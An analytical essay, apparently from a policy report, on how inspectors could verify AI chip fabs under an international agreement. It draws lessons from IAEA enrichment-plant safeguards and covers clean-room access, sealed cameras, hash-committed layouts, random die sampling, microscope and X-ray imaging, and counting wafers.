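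Inspectors at uranium enrichment plants wanted to see the pipes, but operators wanted to keep them out of the centrifuge hall because the design of the rotors and bearings was a trade secret that could also help another country build a bomb. An early IAEA article acknowledged that the agency had no experience of safeguarding such plants. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from the US national laboratory PNNL, a former agency official recalls that the operator of the Dutch plant at Almelo refused to let inspectors in. They could inspect the outside, he explains, but this did not allow them to give any assurance that the plant was not enriching uranium to higher levels.

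Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, reports that disagreements of this kind had held up a standard approach for over a decade. From 1980 to 1983, the project brought together Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany, with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany enriched uranium jointly, but they struggled to agree even among themselves. Walker found that by late 1981 the British and West Germans feared the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors about Almelo. Meanwhile, US laboratories were studying the planned US plant. One such study was *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981).

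The six governments never settled whether inspectors should look for undeclared activities. West Germany and Japan disagreed with the United States about it, but all six could accept the same list of technical measures. Negotiators on chips might not need to settle that question either, provided they can agree on what an inspector may do in a clean room.

The project's main answer was "limited-frequency unannounced access". Peter Tempus, then head of the IAEA's safeguards department, writes in *Progress in safeguards* that the project recommended it in early 1983 and that the agency began negotiating it with certain states. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) describes how it later worked. Inspectors visit the hall 4 to 14 times a year at times the country cannot predict, and typically ask to enter within two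 hours of notifying the authorities. Some countries do not allow these visits at night, at weekends or on holidays.

Inside the hall, inspectors look for changes to the pipes and for unreported equipment that could feed uranium in or take it out. They compare what they see with reference photographs, which normally stay at the plant in a container that the authorities and the IAEA have jointly sealed. They can also measure enrichment through the pipe wall and wipe surfaces for traces of highly enriched uranium. In principle, the rules let them sample the gas in the hall, but Durst and colleagues note that operators seldom allow it. Inspectors do not need to verify the rotors, bearings or other parts inside the casing. The operator can therefore hide nearly everything a competitor wants without withholding much that matters for compliance.

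Durst and colleagues advise designers to plan new plants with inspection in mind. Pipes should be labelled or coloured and run where inspectors can trace them from end to end, and screens that show process conditions should have covers. Inspectors should be able to walk the whole hall, with no hidden spaces next to it. A company building a new fab could apply this advice at little cost by giving machines a visitor screen that shows no recipe and keeping wafer carrier routes in view.

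### How well the access has worked

*Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) explains that the original approach did not address an operator who secretly brought in extra uranium, enriched it to the usual low level and took it away. The pipes would look entirely normal. The IAEA later added random inspections and a "mailbox", through which the operator regularly files declarations before knowing whether inspectors will come to check them.

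Larger plants also made surprise visits less effective. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, modelled a plant of eight units whose operator reconnects one unit and feeds it from the other seven. Starting with ten days' stored output, it could make 17 "significant quantities" of weapons-grade uranium a month (the IAEA's term for roughly the amount that could go into one nuclear explosive). Reconnecting the unit and making the first significant quantity might take only days, while even 14 visits a year are on average 26 days apart. Boyer and colleagues concluded that unannounced visits are workable against this danger only if cheating would take 20 to 30 days, which is likely only at small plants. Walker and Goldston (2017), in *Timely Verification at Large-Scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, also found timely detection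 difficult at large plants.

The visits have nevertheless remained in use. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Uranium Enrichment Safeguards* lists them alongside random inspections and surface wipes. On 21 January 2023, inspectors on a surprise visit to Iran's underground Fordow plant discovered changes to two cascades that Iran should have reported, according to Gulf News' *UN starts stricter checks after Iran boosts nuclear enrichment*. Samples from the next day contained particles enriched to as much as 83.7 percent, which Iran attributed to unintended fluctuations. Iran then allowed more frequent surprise inspections at Fordow. However, BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that Iran had removed some monitoring equipment elsewhere and was obstructing an inquiry into its past activities.

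The government that allowed this access could end it. NucNet reported in March 2026 that inspectors had not been on site at Natanz, Iran's largest enrichment plant, since June 2025. Iran has never admitted them to its fourth declared enrichment plant, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026). The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month. It told Iran as early as July 2025 that a check of its stock was overdue, and warned in a January 2026 letter that it could not reach a positive conclusion without declarations and access (IAEA, 2026).

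Inspectors would have a longer time to come across an undeclared batch in a fab than in a centrifuge plant, but they would find it harder to recognise. Wafers take about three months to pass through a fab. If inspectors came at random 4 times a year, they would have about a 63 percent chance of being there at some point while a given batch was in the building, and at 14 times a year about 97 percent. But they would probably not recognise the batch. Reconnected pipes in a centrifuge plant are visible evidence of cheating, whereas a carrier of undeclared AI chips looks exactly like a carrier of phone processors, and the same machines process both. To learn anything from the carrier, inspectors would have to read its label, compare it with the production records and perhaps have the host take out a wafer.

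In a fab, the equivalent of the cascade pipes would be the machines, doors, storage areas and carrier routes. Inspectors could compare these with an earlier record and notice a new lithography machine or an opening in a wall. This would help confirm how much the plant could make and where wafers could leave, but not what it was making.

### Bringing in cameras, seals and instruments

As with the OPCW's analysers, each side would worry that the other had rigged the equipment. A camera or label reader might contain a hidden memory, microphone or transmitter. The equipment could also contaminate the clean room. Cooling fans blow out dust, soft plastics and adhesives give off vapours, and screw holes are hard to wipe clean. Even a seal can contaminate the room if its label sheds fibres or its glue dissolves in cleaning alcohol. A powerful radio can also disturb sensitive measurements.

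At nuclear plants, according to Durst and colleagues, the operator's safety staff must approve the IAEA's equipment before inspectors use it. The agency normally gets a dedicated storeroom of about 4 by 4 metres, and permanently installed instruments send their data through a heavy, tamper-resistant cable. Plant staff learn to recognise seals so they don't break them by accident. Inspectors also have a laser scanner that records a building in three dimensions, but its images are so detailed that both sides have to control where the data goes. Inspectors commonly set up temporary cameras during the annual stocktaking to watch uranium cylinders moving to and from the process, but operators or national authorities typically do not allow them in the cascade halls.

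A chip agreement could use random selection to guard against hidden parts. Suppose inspectors supply ten identical cameras, and the host randomly picks one to use and four to take apart. If the inspectors had hidden transmitters in two of the ten, the host would have a two-in-three chance of finding at least one. The chance that one rigged camera went into the fab and the other went undetected would be about 11 percent, and rigging more or fewer cameras would not improve the inspectors' odds. This assumes that the host can recognise a transmitter, which is more plausible for a simple camera than for a device with complex chips and software. If the host supplied the cameras, the inspectors could make the random picks.

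The inspectors and the host could then wipe down the chosen camera, test it for particles and vapours, and bring it in through an airlock in two bags, removing one bag on each side of the airlock. The camera should then stay in the clean room, in a locked cabinet with one seal from each party. This would avoid repeating the procedure and would keep the images in the building. Inspectors would check their seal on the next visit before using the camera. If the camera broke, they would replace it from a stock that both parties had already tested, and the host would keep or destroy the old one, including its memory.

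Inspectors may not need the images. Goldston and colleagues suggest cameras for cascade halls, with software that reports changed pipes or the presence of people without releasing a picture. Each instrument might send two bits every six hours, one for whether it is working and one for whether a human should come and look. The false-alarm rate would have to be extremely low. Boyer and colleagues describe a similar system of coloured status lights for operators who fear information leaks, but point out that it gives inspectors no data to check that the remote equipment has worked. A fab camera that reported only "no change" would therefore need an occasional test, such as an inspector deliberately walking past it.

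### Six ways to watch the floor

The following comparison is an illustration and does not come from a treaty or published proposal.

| Option | What it can confirm | What it reveals | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing gallery | The line exists and is running; a rough count of machines in sight | Part of the layout and some machine models | Very little if the fab has windows |
| Host-carried camera | Doors, machines and carrier labels that inspectors ask to see | Whatever the host films | Staff time; proof that the picture is live |
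| Fixed cameras with a masked view | Movement through chosen doors or openings at all hours | Traffic over time, and so production trends | Installation, testing and repairs |
| Escorted entry on a set route | Machine numbers, changes to the building, labels that inspectors choose | Machine models, layout and anything left uncovered | Training, gowning and covering screens |
| Trained resident inspectors | The same at any hour, and what is normal for the plant | The most, because they learn more every month | Permanent staff and escorts |
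| No entry at all | What crosses the boundary | Total traffic, but little about the process | Heavy reliance on exit checks, samples and records |

The gallery is not much use for verification, because its windows usually face the parts of the floor that the company is happy to show. A camera carried by the host is much better if the inspectors direct it. They could ask the operator to go down a particular aisle or hold up a number they had just chosen, which would make it difficult to pass off an old recording as live. Fixed markers on the walls, whose positions the inspectors had checked earlier, would help show that the camera was in that building. The host could still delay the camera's arrival at an awkward spot, and it would learn what the inspectors were interested in from their requests.

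For a fixed camera, a metal plate over part of the lens would be a better mask than software. With software, the whole picture still exists in memory, and the host has to trust that nobody can recover it. Both sides can examine a plate. The plate could narrow the view so much that the camera shows only whether a carrier passes through an opening in the wall.

Resident inspectors would be the hardest for a host to fool because they would know the fab's routines, such as how often a gas alarm goes off and which storage bay is usually empty. But an expert who spends two years in a leading fab could learn a great deal about how the company solves problems, so residents would be more acceptable at the exits than on the floor. A US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles provides a precedent. Under it, American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk from 1988 and checked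 large loads leaving the gate, without working in the production halls. However, a box of wafers is much harder to spot at a gate than a missile stage.

A sensible inspection plan would include few routine visits but keep the right to make more. If a fab is still under construction, inspectors could survey it before the machines arrive, when there are almost no process secrets to see and every shaft and doorway is open. Durst and colleagues report that the IAEA may visit enrichment plants monthly or quarterly during construction. Once production begins, masked cameras could watch a few openings, and a pair of trained inspectors could walk a set route a few times a year at short notice. They should also be allowed to choose a few detours at random, because a host that knew the whole route in advance could hide things away from it. Existing fabs would instead need a longer first visit, perhaps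 during planned maintenance, because it would be too late for the early survey.

### Contamination as an excuse

A host could delay inspectors by citing problems that also occur in honest fabs, such as a rise in particle counts, a gas alarm, a machine open for repair or expired inspector training. An hour might be enough to undermine the inspection, because overhead vehicles can move a carrier to another part of the plant in minutes. The two-hour limit used at centrifuge plants, where reconnecting a cascade takes much longer, would not by itself stop someone from moving a few carriers. The fab would also have to preserve a record of where every carrier was when the notice arrived.

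Centrifuge plants have a similar problem with maintenance. Goldston and colleagues note that an operator could get around most of the proposed monitoring by declaring a unit out of service. If operators did this often, inspectors would not have the resources to follow up every time. Even a clear deadline can be disputed. An unofficial English translation of the Swiss government's *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021* (2021) gives inspectors access within two hours of their arrival, while the German text counts the two hours from the announcement.

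Inspectors would have to follow safety rules. The UK government (2024) text of an agreement with the IAEA restates that the agency must respect health and safety provisions in force, and a chip agreement would surely contain something similar. But a real hazard affects the fab as well as the inspectors. If the air is unsafe, the host's staff should be outside too. If particle counts are too high to admit two people in coveralls, the fab should have stopped opening machines in that area or set aside the affected wafers. If production continues normally while inspectors are kept out, that is good evidence that the stated hazard is an excuse.

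Records can help with the less obvious cases. A fab automatically logs particle counts, gas alarms, door openings and machine stoppages, with the time of each. A genuine problem will often have started before the notice, and should be followed by repairs, test wafers or a maintenance report. The host could cover the recipe details and still show the times. It could also falsify the log, so a few particle counters and gas detectors should be under both sides' seals and show only whether the level is above the agreed limit. The host could still raise a particle count deliberately, for instance by shaking a dusty cloth near the sensor, but to be convincing it would have to interrupt its own production.

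Repeated delays are stronger evidence of concealment than a single delay. Suppose the sealed instruments show that an area is closed for genuine reasons on 2 percent of days. If the host is honest, the chance of finding the area closed on at least three of ten surprise visits is less than one in a thousand. This calculation assumes that closures are independent, which they would not be if all ten visits fell during one long repair, so inspectors should treat a surprising result as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

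The simplest protection is to agree on the limits in advance. A facility agreement could state the particle level at which an area closes, the number of inspectors who may enter together and how long their training remains valid. It could also require a host that denies entry to offer an alternative within the same two hours, such as a live camera, a view from the next aisle or seals on the exits until the area reopens. A host with a real gas leak would lose nothing by letting inspectors seal the exits from outside.

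## Confirming a chip's agreed features without seeing the process

Inspectors could look for a governance feature in the chips or in the machines that make them. Baker suggests examining chips soon after production, and warns that inspecting the machines might be technically harder, disrupt the plant more and raise stronger concerns about information security. The machines would also be poor evidence, because a lithography machine prints whatever photomask its operators load and could make both compliant and non-compliant chips on the same day.

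In Baker's sketch, inspectors pick chips at random by their identifiers and verify that nobody has tampered with them. The following procedure is my own illustration of how they might do this at a fab, not one from a treaty or published proposal. The chip's designer commits to a layout before production starts. Inspectors later draw dies at random, which travel under seal to a laboratory that both sides run. Technicians test every die electrically, then take a few apart and compare them with the layout under a microscope.

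### Committing to a design

Inspectors need a layout to compare the dies with, but the designer will not want to hand over the file. A designer that keeps the file until after the inspection could edit the layout to match what the inspectors found.

A cryptographic hash avoids this problem. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but moving one wire by a nanometre gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 string, or to work back from the string to an unknown layout. The designer can therefore give inspectors the hash before production and keep the file. If the designer later shows them the file, they can recalculate the hash and see whether anything has changed.

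The designer should add a long secret random number to the file before hashing it. Otherwise an inspector with a leaked layout could hash it and find out whether the fab was making that design.

The designer can also prove what is in one part of the layout without showing the whole file. It cuts the layout into small tiles, adds a different random number to each, and hashes each tile together with its number. It then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until only one string remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. An 800-square-millimetre die cut into 0.1-millimetre squares would have 80,000 tiles. To prove that a tile belongs to the committed design, the designer shows the tile, its random number and about 17 other hashes, which reveal nothing about the rest of the chip.

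The inspectors need to see only the governed region, meaning the tiles that contain the governance feature and its connections to the rest of the chip. Engineers from both sides would read this part of the design and check that the circuit does what the agreement requires. This check is necessary because a designer can commit to a layout that lacks a key circuit. If negotiators agreed on a standard public circuit, the engineers would have less to read and the designer would have less to keep secret, but each fab would still have to adapt the layout to its own process.

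Inspectors also cannot compare a hash with a die, because two photographs of the same transistor differ slightly and their hashes would have nothing in common. Fabs also deliberately distort the shapes on a photomask so that they print correctly on the wafer. The hash therefore fixes which file the inspectors use, but they still have to compare that file with the silicon and decide how much difference to tolerate.

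### Drawing the dies

Neither side should be able to control which dies the laboratory receives. Suppose the host lists 1,000 finished wafers. The host secretly chooses the number 814, and the inspectors choose 522. The sum is 1,336, and subtracting 1,000 leaves 336, so the die comes from wafer 336. If one side revealed its number first, the other could pick a number that led to a convenient wafer. Each side therefore publishes a hash of its number, again with a secret random string, before either reveals its number. The result is random as long as at least one side chooses its number at random. For a larger sample, they can feed the result into a public program that generates as many wafer numbers as they need.

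The inspectors could then name a position on the wafer and have the host supply the nearest working die. This would limit the host's choice of die without showing the inspectors which dies had failed.

The number of chips they need follows from a short calculation. If a share f of the chips is non-compliant, a random chip is compliant with probability 1 − f, and n random chips are all compliant with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The inspectors decide on the largest chance b that they will accept of missing every non-compliant chip. They then need

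n = ln(b) / ln(1 − f)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For b = 5 percent, this gives the following numbers:

| Share of chips that are non-compliant | Number in a batch of 27,000 | Chips to test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,350 | 59 |
| 1% | 270 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 27 | About 2,995 |

The number of chips that must be tested to detect a given rate of violation hardly depends on the size of the batch, unless the sample is a large part of it. Testing 59 chips is enough to detect a violation in 5 percent of the chips, whether the batch has 27,000 or 27 million. But a fixed number of altered chips is harder to find in a larger batch because they make up a smaller share of it.

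Baker uses an equivalent formula for a hypothetical world with 2.5 billion AI chips. If a serious violation required 100,000 of them, inspectors would have to examine about 58,000 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of detection. If it required only 10,000, they would have to examine about 580,000. A quick electrical test might be practical at that scale, but a test that destroys the chip would not. Sampling at a few fabs is easier, because inspectors can examine each batch before its chips are mixed with chips from elsewhere.

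### What the formula assumes

The formula holds only if the inspectors choose at random from the whole output. If the host leaves a wafer off the list, the inspectors cannot select it.

Dies from the same wafer are also not independent, because they normally all come from the same photomasks. A host that wanted to omit the feature would most likely use different masks for whole wafers, so inspectors would learn little more from testing sixty dies from one wafer than from testing one. If 10 of the 1,000 wafers were non-compliant, inspectors would need dies from about 258 different wafers for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. This is slightly below the 299 in the table because the inspectors never draw the same wafer twice.

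The formula also holds only if the test never misses a non-compliant chip. If the test misses half of them at random, the inspectors can compensate by testing 598 chips instead of 299. But a larger sample doesn't help if the test always misses one kind of alteration, and a host with time to study the test would look for an alteration it misses.

If a test wrongly fails one compliant chip in 1,000, a sample of 299 compliant chips has about a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The agreement should therefore treat a failed chip as a reason to repeat the test and draw more dies from the same wafer, not as proof of a violation.

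### Sealing and electrical tests

As in chemical inspections, the host's staff would handle the sample and could keep a duplicate, here a second die from the same wafer. Both sides would photograph the chosen die's edge under a microscope, since the saw leaves a pattern of tiny nicks and scratches that would be very hard to copy. The host's staff would then put the die in a clean container and close it with one seal from each party. When the two sides opened the container at the laboratory, they would check the die against the photographs. A laboratory on the fab's site would shorten the journey and avoid the need for permission to take the dies abroad.

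Electrical tests come first because they leave the die intact. Equipment sends signals to the governed circuit and checks the response. If the agreement requires a limit on links between chips, the test might request a forbidden connection and confirm that the chip blocks it. For an identity circuit, the test might load a temporary key and check that the circuit can sign a message without revealing the key. Inspectors could also confirm features by checking the masks, or when the permanent key is loaded, which often happens later.

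Scher and Thiergart explain that a chip could prove its location by answering servers in different parts of the world, which would time each answer. If somebody extracted the chip's private key, another device could answer in its place. An electrical test can show that the identity circuit works, but it gives much less evidence of how well the circuit would resist a determined attempt to extract the key.

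A test also cannot rule out that the feature switches off under some unusual condition. A circuit with a 64-bit input has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. Even at a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about 585 years. Inspectors therefore also need some evidence of what is physically in the chip.

### Comparing silicon with the layout

Endres Puschner and colleagues carried out probably the most relevant experiment in 2023, with help from Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes how they compared four chips, from the 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre generations, with their design files. Altering finished chips was impractical, so one researcher secretly made 40 small changes to the design files instead. The others had to find the differences without knowing what to look for or where.

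The team first used chemical and mechanical methods to expose the lowest layers of each chip, which contain the transistors, and took several thousand images with a scanning electron microscope. Software then compared the images with the layout, one standard cell (a ready-made block of a few transistors that performs a simple logical operation) at a time. The team found 37 of the 40 changes, including every change in the three older generations. The three it missed were at 28 nanometres, where a speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells. The software also wrongly flagged 500 of the more than 1.5 million cells.

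Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, analysed the same images with a new method. Their software checked whether another type fitted a cell better than the expected type, rather than whether the cell looked different from the expected type. It detected all 40 changes and raised fewer false alarms for three of the four chips. But the researchers also found that some cells with different functions look practically the same in these images, most often at 28 nanometres. They recommend that designers of high-security chips avoid these cells, and they expect that doing so would take little extra space and barely reduce performance. An agreement could impose the same rule on the governed region.

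These results are encouraging for a small part of a chip, but they come from chips made with much older technology than today's leading AI chips. The method also examined only the lowest layers, so checking the wiring above them would require more images. At about one false alarm per 3,000 cells, a governed region with a million cells would produce roughly 330. Someone would have to look at each one, or the software would have to check it against another image.

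Imaging only the governed region is much faster than imaging the whole die, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the microscope needs one pixel for every 5 nanometres and spends a microsecond on each. One square millimetre of a single layer then has 40 billion pixels and takes about 11 hours. The same layer across a whole 800-square-millimetre die would take about a year. These figures leave out the time needed to prepare the die, move it and retake bad images. With several microscopes, a laboratory could image the governed region of perhaps ten dies during an inspection, which is far fewer than 299.

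Ten matching dies prove little by themselves. If a violation affected 26 percent of the wafers, inspectors could still have a 5 percent chance of missing it. Imaging would mainly show that the normal production design contains the agreed circuit, while inspectors would use the larger number of electrical tests to look for rarer exceptions.

### Looking inside with X-rays

Imaging a die with an electron microscope destroys it, because electrons penetrate only a short distance and technicians have to remove the chip layer by layer. X-rays penetrate much further. No available X-ray lens can resolve the smallest parts of a chip, but a method called ptychography works without a lens. A machine moves the sample through an X-ray beam in tiny steps, so that each illuminated spot overlaps the next, and a detector records the pattern of scattered X-rays at each step. A computer then calculates what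 structure would have produced these patterns. Repeating the scan from many angles allows the computer to build a three-dimensional image.

In 2017 Holler and colleagues used this method to image a chip made with 22-nanometre technology at a resolution of 14.6 nanometres, according to *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022). Several of the same researchers improved this to 4 nanometres in 2024, fine enough to show the transistors of a modern commercial chip. EPFL's *X-ray world record* explains that they found the beam was wobbling slightly, so they replaced each long exposure with many short ones, which let the software correct for the movement.

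The sample was less than 5 micrometres across. The X-rays didn't destroy it, but cutting it out with a beam of charged particles destroyed the chip. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that collecting the data took 40 hours. An 800-square-millimetre die has about 40 million times the sample's area, so a complete scan at that speed would take around 186,000 years. A planned upgrade to the X-ray source could in theory reduce the 40 hours to one, but scanning the whole die would still take more than 4,600 years.

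Researchers can cover larger areas in less detail. *LamNI* describes an instrument for flat samples that imaged a piece of a 16-nanometre chip almost 50 micrometres wide at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. By joining scans, it can cover up to 12 by 12 millimetres, less than a fifth of a large AI die. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* reports a 12.5-hour scan of a piece about 25 by 93 micrometres. The first stage of the reference reconstruction then took 362 hours on eight graphics processors. At that scanning rate, one square millimetre would take about seven months and a whole AI die nearly 500 years, not counting the computing.

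Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) say in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that such methods still lack the throughput for large-scale inspection. They hope to collect data faster by making use of chips' flat layers. This would also reduce the radiation, which can damage the chip.

The most detailed of these images need a synchrotron, a building-sized particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. A joint laboratory is unlikely to have one. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (February 2026) reports a three-dimensional resolution of 77 nanometres with laboratory equipment. That is fine enough to show a chip's larger wires, but not the transistors of a leading-edge chip. For the next few years, inspectors who want to check a governed circuit in detail will probably have to destroy the die.

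### Lessons from nuclear warheads

An image of the governed region would show inspectors some of the fab's transistors as well as the agreed circuit. If the chip is not on sale, the two sides could use an information barrier to keep the image secret, as chemical inspectors do with their blinded analyser.

Nuclear weapons experts have studied such barriers in more detail. If a state promises to dismantle a warhead, it must show that a closed container holds a real one. A radiation detector could help, because plutonium emits gamma rays with characteristic energies, but the complete measurement could also reveal secrets about the warhead's design. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002. In their approach, a computer behind the barrier analyses the measurement, and its only output is a light for each agreed question, such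 as whether the container holds more than a certain amount of plutonium. Britain and Norway later built a simpler device together. No treaty has yet relied on such a device to confirm that a state has dismantled a warhead.

Specialists distinguish attribute tests from template comparisons. An attribute is a property the object must have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. A template is a secret measurement of a reference object, and the device reports only whether the next object matches it. A template can be much more specific than an attribute, but it is useless if the reference object was a fake.

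Both approaches would work for chips. The electrical tests check attributes, and the comparison with the layout uses a template. A chip inspection has the advantage that nobody has to trust a reference chip chosen by the host, because engineers from both sides can read the governed part of the layout and the hash prevents anyone from changing it later.

### A box that answers "match" or "no match"

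An information barrier for chips could combine a mask, an electron microscope and a small computer. A technician would thin the back of the die only over the governed region, leaving thick silicon everywhere else. The microscope could then image only that region, regardless of what its operators or software did. This is safer than imaging the entire die and relying on a computer to delete most of the picture.

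The microscope would send its images directly to a computer with no network connection or permanent storage. The computer would load the committed tiles, check their hashes and compare the silicon with the layout, cell by cell. If a cell looked wrong, the microscope would photograph it up to three more times, in case dust had caused the mismatch. One of two lamps would then light up, for "match" or "no match". Cutting the power would erase the images. The die would stay in a jointly sealed container until both sides had accepted the answer, and the host could then destroy it.

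Before the inspectors trust the device's "match" lamp, they should see that it can detect a mismatch. They could use the German team's method and change the reference instead of the chip. Before some of the tests, they would secretly tell the computer to replace a few randomly chosen cells in the layout with other types. The device should then report "no match" for a genuine die. If it detected 59 out of 59 such changes, the inspectors could be about 95 percent confident that it detects at least 95 percent of changes of that kind. They would need to agree on the kinds in advance, because a device that detects a missing cell may still overlook a broken wire.

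### Who would build and trust the box

Neither side would trust a device that the other had built alone. The two sides could design it together from ordinary parts, share the software and build several copies. They could then randomly choose one copy to use and others to take apart, as with the cameras for the clean room.

This would work better for the computer than for the microscope, which is large and expensive and runs a lot of its manufacturer's own software. Both sides could treat the microscope as untrustworthy. If it never left the host's country and was connected only to the comparison computer, any secretly stored images could not easily get out. The inspectors would test it with their altered references on every visit and leave it under both sides' seals between visits.

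Researchers at Princeton University built a prototype barrier for warheads around the 6502, a simple processor from the 1970s. They reasoned that nobody at that time would have hidden a backdoor for warhead inspections in a chip. A chip laboratory could hardly do the same, because it has far more data to compare. A gamma-ray measurement may contain a few thousand numbers, while an image of one layer of a one-square-millimetre region contains about 40 billion pixels. The comparison would need a modern computer, so the two sides would have to trust chips that are difficult to check. They could reduce the risk by buying the computer from a randomly chosen shop, or by running the comparison on two machines, one from each side, and accepting a match only if both agreed.

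### What the answers reveal

A yes-or-no answer can reveal at most one bit of information, and an expected answer reveals much less. If a compliant chip matches 99.9 percent of the time, each answer gives the inspectors about 0.01 bits on average, so 299 answers would add up to only about three bits.

Inspectors could work out secret dimensions if they were free to choose what the device checks. Suppose a secret part of a transistor could have any of 1,000 widths. If inspectors can load their own reference and test whether the part is wider than the middle value, each result halves the remaining range, and ten results are enough to find the width. They could do something similar by repeatedly changing how much difference the device allows. The committed layout and the tolerance should therefore stay the same for the whole inspection. The altered references used to test the device should only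 swap one standard cell for another, and never change a cell's dimensions.

If some dies take longer to check than others, inspectors might infer how often the microscope had to repeat an image. The device should therefore spend the same amount of time on every die, waiting if it finishes early. Inspectors would also learn something about production quality if ordinary defects caused frequent mismatches. The host could reduce this leak by sending only dies that had passed its own tests, as in the sampling method above.

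This effort may not be worthwhile for a chip that anyone can buy. The host might prefer to let two inspectors look at images of one square millimetre, which would also be more convincing than a lamp.

### Objections to checking finished chips

Harack and colleagues object that no known non-destructive method can check a complex chip. Judging by the X-ray experiments, this is still true for the transistors of a leading-edge AI chip. But inspectors who sample can destroy the dies they examine. Manufacturers in many industries destroy a few products to learn about the rest, and losing ten dies out of 27,000 would cost the fab very little. The objection is much stronger if an agreement requires certainty about a particular chip, because inspectors would have to take it apart to be sure of what is inside.

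They also point out that nobody can prove that two chips are identical. Even chips made as agreed differ, since every die has its own small defects and variations. A sample therefore can't prove that an unexamined chip has the agreed feature, and can only support a statement such as "probably fewer than 1 percent of these wafers lack the feature". This statement is more informative than it would be for objects made one at a time, because the chips share photomasks. Whether it is good enough depends on what a few chips without the feature could do.

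Harack and colleagues raise the most serious concern, that a single altered chip may be enough. Inspectors would have to examine 25,650 of 27,000 chips to have a 95 percent chance of finding the one that was altered. Missing it might be tolerable if the agreement limits how much computing power a country can use to train AI models, because large training runs need thousands of chips. It would matter much more if other equipment relied on that chip for accurate reports, or if someone could extract its key and use it to imitate many other chips.

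Designers could make the system depend less on any single chip. If each chip had its own key, someone who stole a key could imitate only that chip. If a chip's reports from a data centre had to match those of several other chips and an independent measurement, one false report would stand out. Sampling would be a poor way to inspect chips under an agreement that depended on every chip being perfect.

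Another option is to put the governance feature outside the AI chip. In Harack and colleagues' scheme for data centres, states would build and install special verification hardware and set up a data centre that both sides had checked. Scher and Thiergart discuss secure processors that sit next to AI chips and control them, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Such a processor could be much simpler than an AI chip, and a fab could probably make it with older technology. In the German experiment, researchers found every change in the chips from the 40-nanometre generation and older, so this hardware would be easier to examine. But each device would be more important than an ordinary AI chip, so inspectors would have to check a larger share of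 these devices.

### Violations that sampling would catch or miss

Inspectors who combined these methods would be good at finding large, consistent violations but poor at finding small or late ones. The table assumes they electrically test 299 dies, each from a different wafer, and compare the governed region of ten dies with the layout.

| Violation | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The feature is missing from all AI chips | The first electrical test finds it |
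| The feature is missing from 5% of the wafers | The electrical tests almost certainly find it |
| The feature works, but every chip has an altered circuit in the governed region | Imaging probably finds it, unless the altered cells look the same |
| A few of the chips have been altered individually | The inspectors almost certainly miss it |
| Non-compliant wafers are not on the list | No sample from the list can find them |
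| Someone alters the chips after the inspection | The inspection comes too early |
| The agreed design has a weakness that neither side noticed | Every chip matches, including its weakness |

Other inspectors would have to catch part of the late tampering. Baker proposes repeating the random checks at data centres and storage sites, and placing video cameras there and along the transport route. Finding the unnoticed weakness requires more engineers to examine the design before production, and perhaps a reward for anyone who finds a fault.

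A host that left 50 wafers off the list that inspectors sample from could pass every test described here and still have about 1,350 AI chips that inspectors had no chance of selecting. The inspectors would need another way to establish that the list was complete.

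## Confirming chip counts without revealing yield

To check whether the host's list is complete, inspectors could count the wafers that enter production and the chips that come out. The two counts together reveal the yield, but either one alone could miss undeclared output. The host can understate how many dies worked if inspectors know only that 1,000 wafers went in. A count of 27,000 finished chips doesn't show, on its own, whether others left by another route.

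Suppose the fab in the earlier example, which declares 27,000 AI chips from 1,000 wafers (60,000 die sites), wants to divert 3,000 undeclared chips to a secret data centre. For simplicity, assume it also tests, cuts and packages its chips on the same site. The fab could get 30,000 working dies from the 1,000 wafers and record 3,000 of them as failures. Or it could start about 111 extra wafers, with 27 good dies each, and keep them off the list.

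### Six places to count

The table is an illustration and does not come from a treaty or published proposal.

| Counting point | What a count confirms | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer entry | How many wafers start production | How busy the plant is; the yield, if the reader also knows the number of good chips | How many dies will work |
| Lithography machine | How often it printed a pattern | The number of layers, and how often the fab repeats a step | Dies that fail later |
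| End of the line | How many wafers the fab finished | How many wafers it lost on the way | How many dies work |
| Wafer test | How many dies work | The yield and the pattern of defects | Wafers that never reach the tester |
| Packaging | How many dies become usable products | Packaging losses and the size of orders | Dies that leave before packaging |
| Shipping gate | How many declared chips leave | Sales and their timing | Chips that leave disguised as something else |

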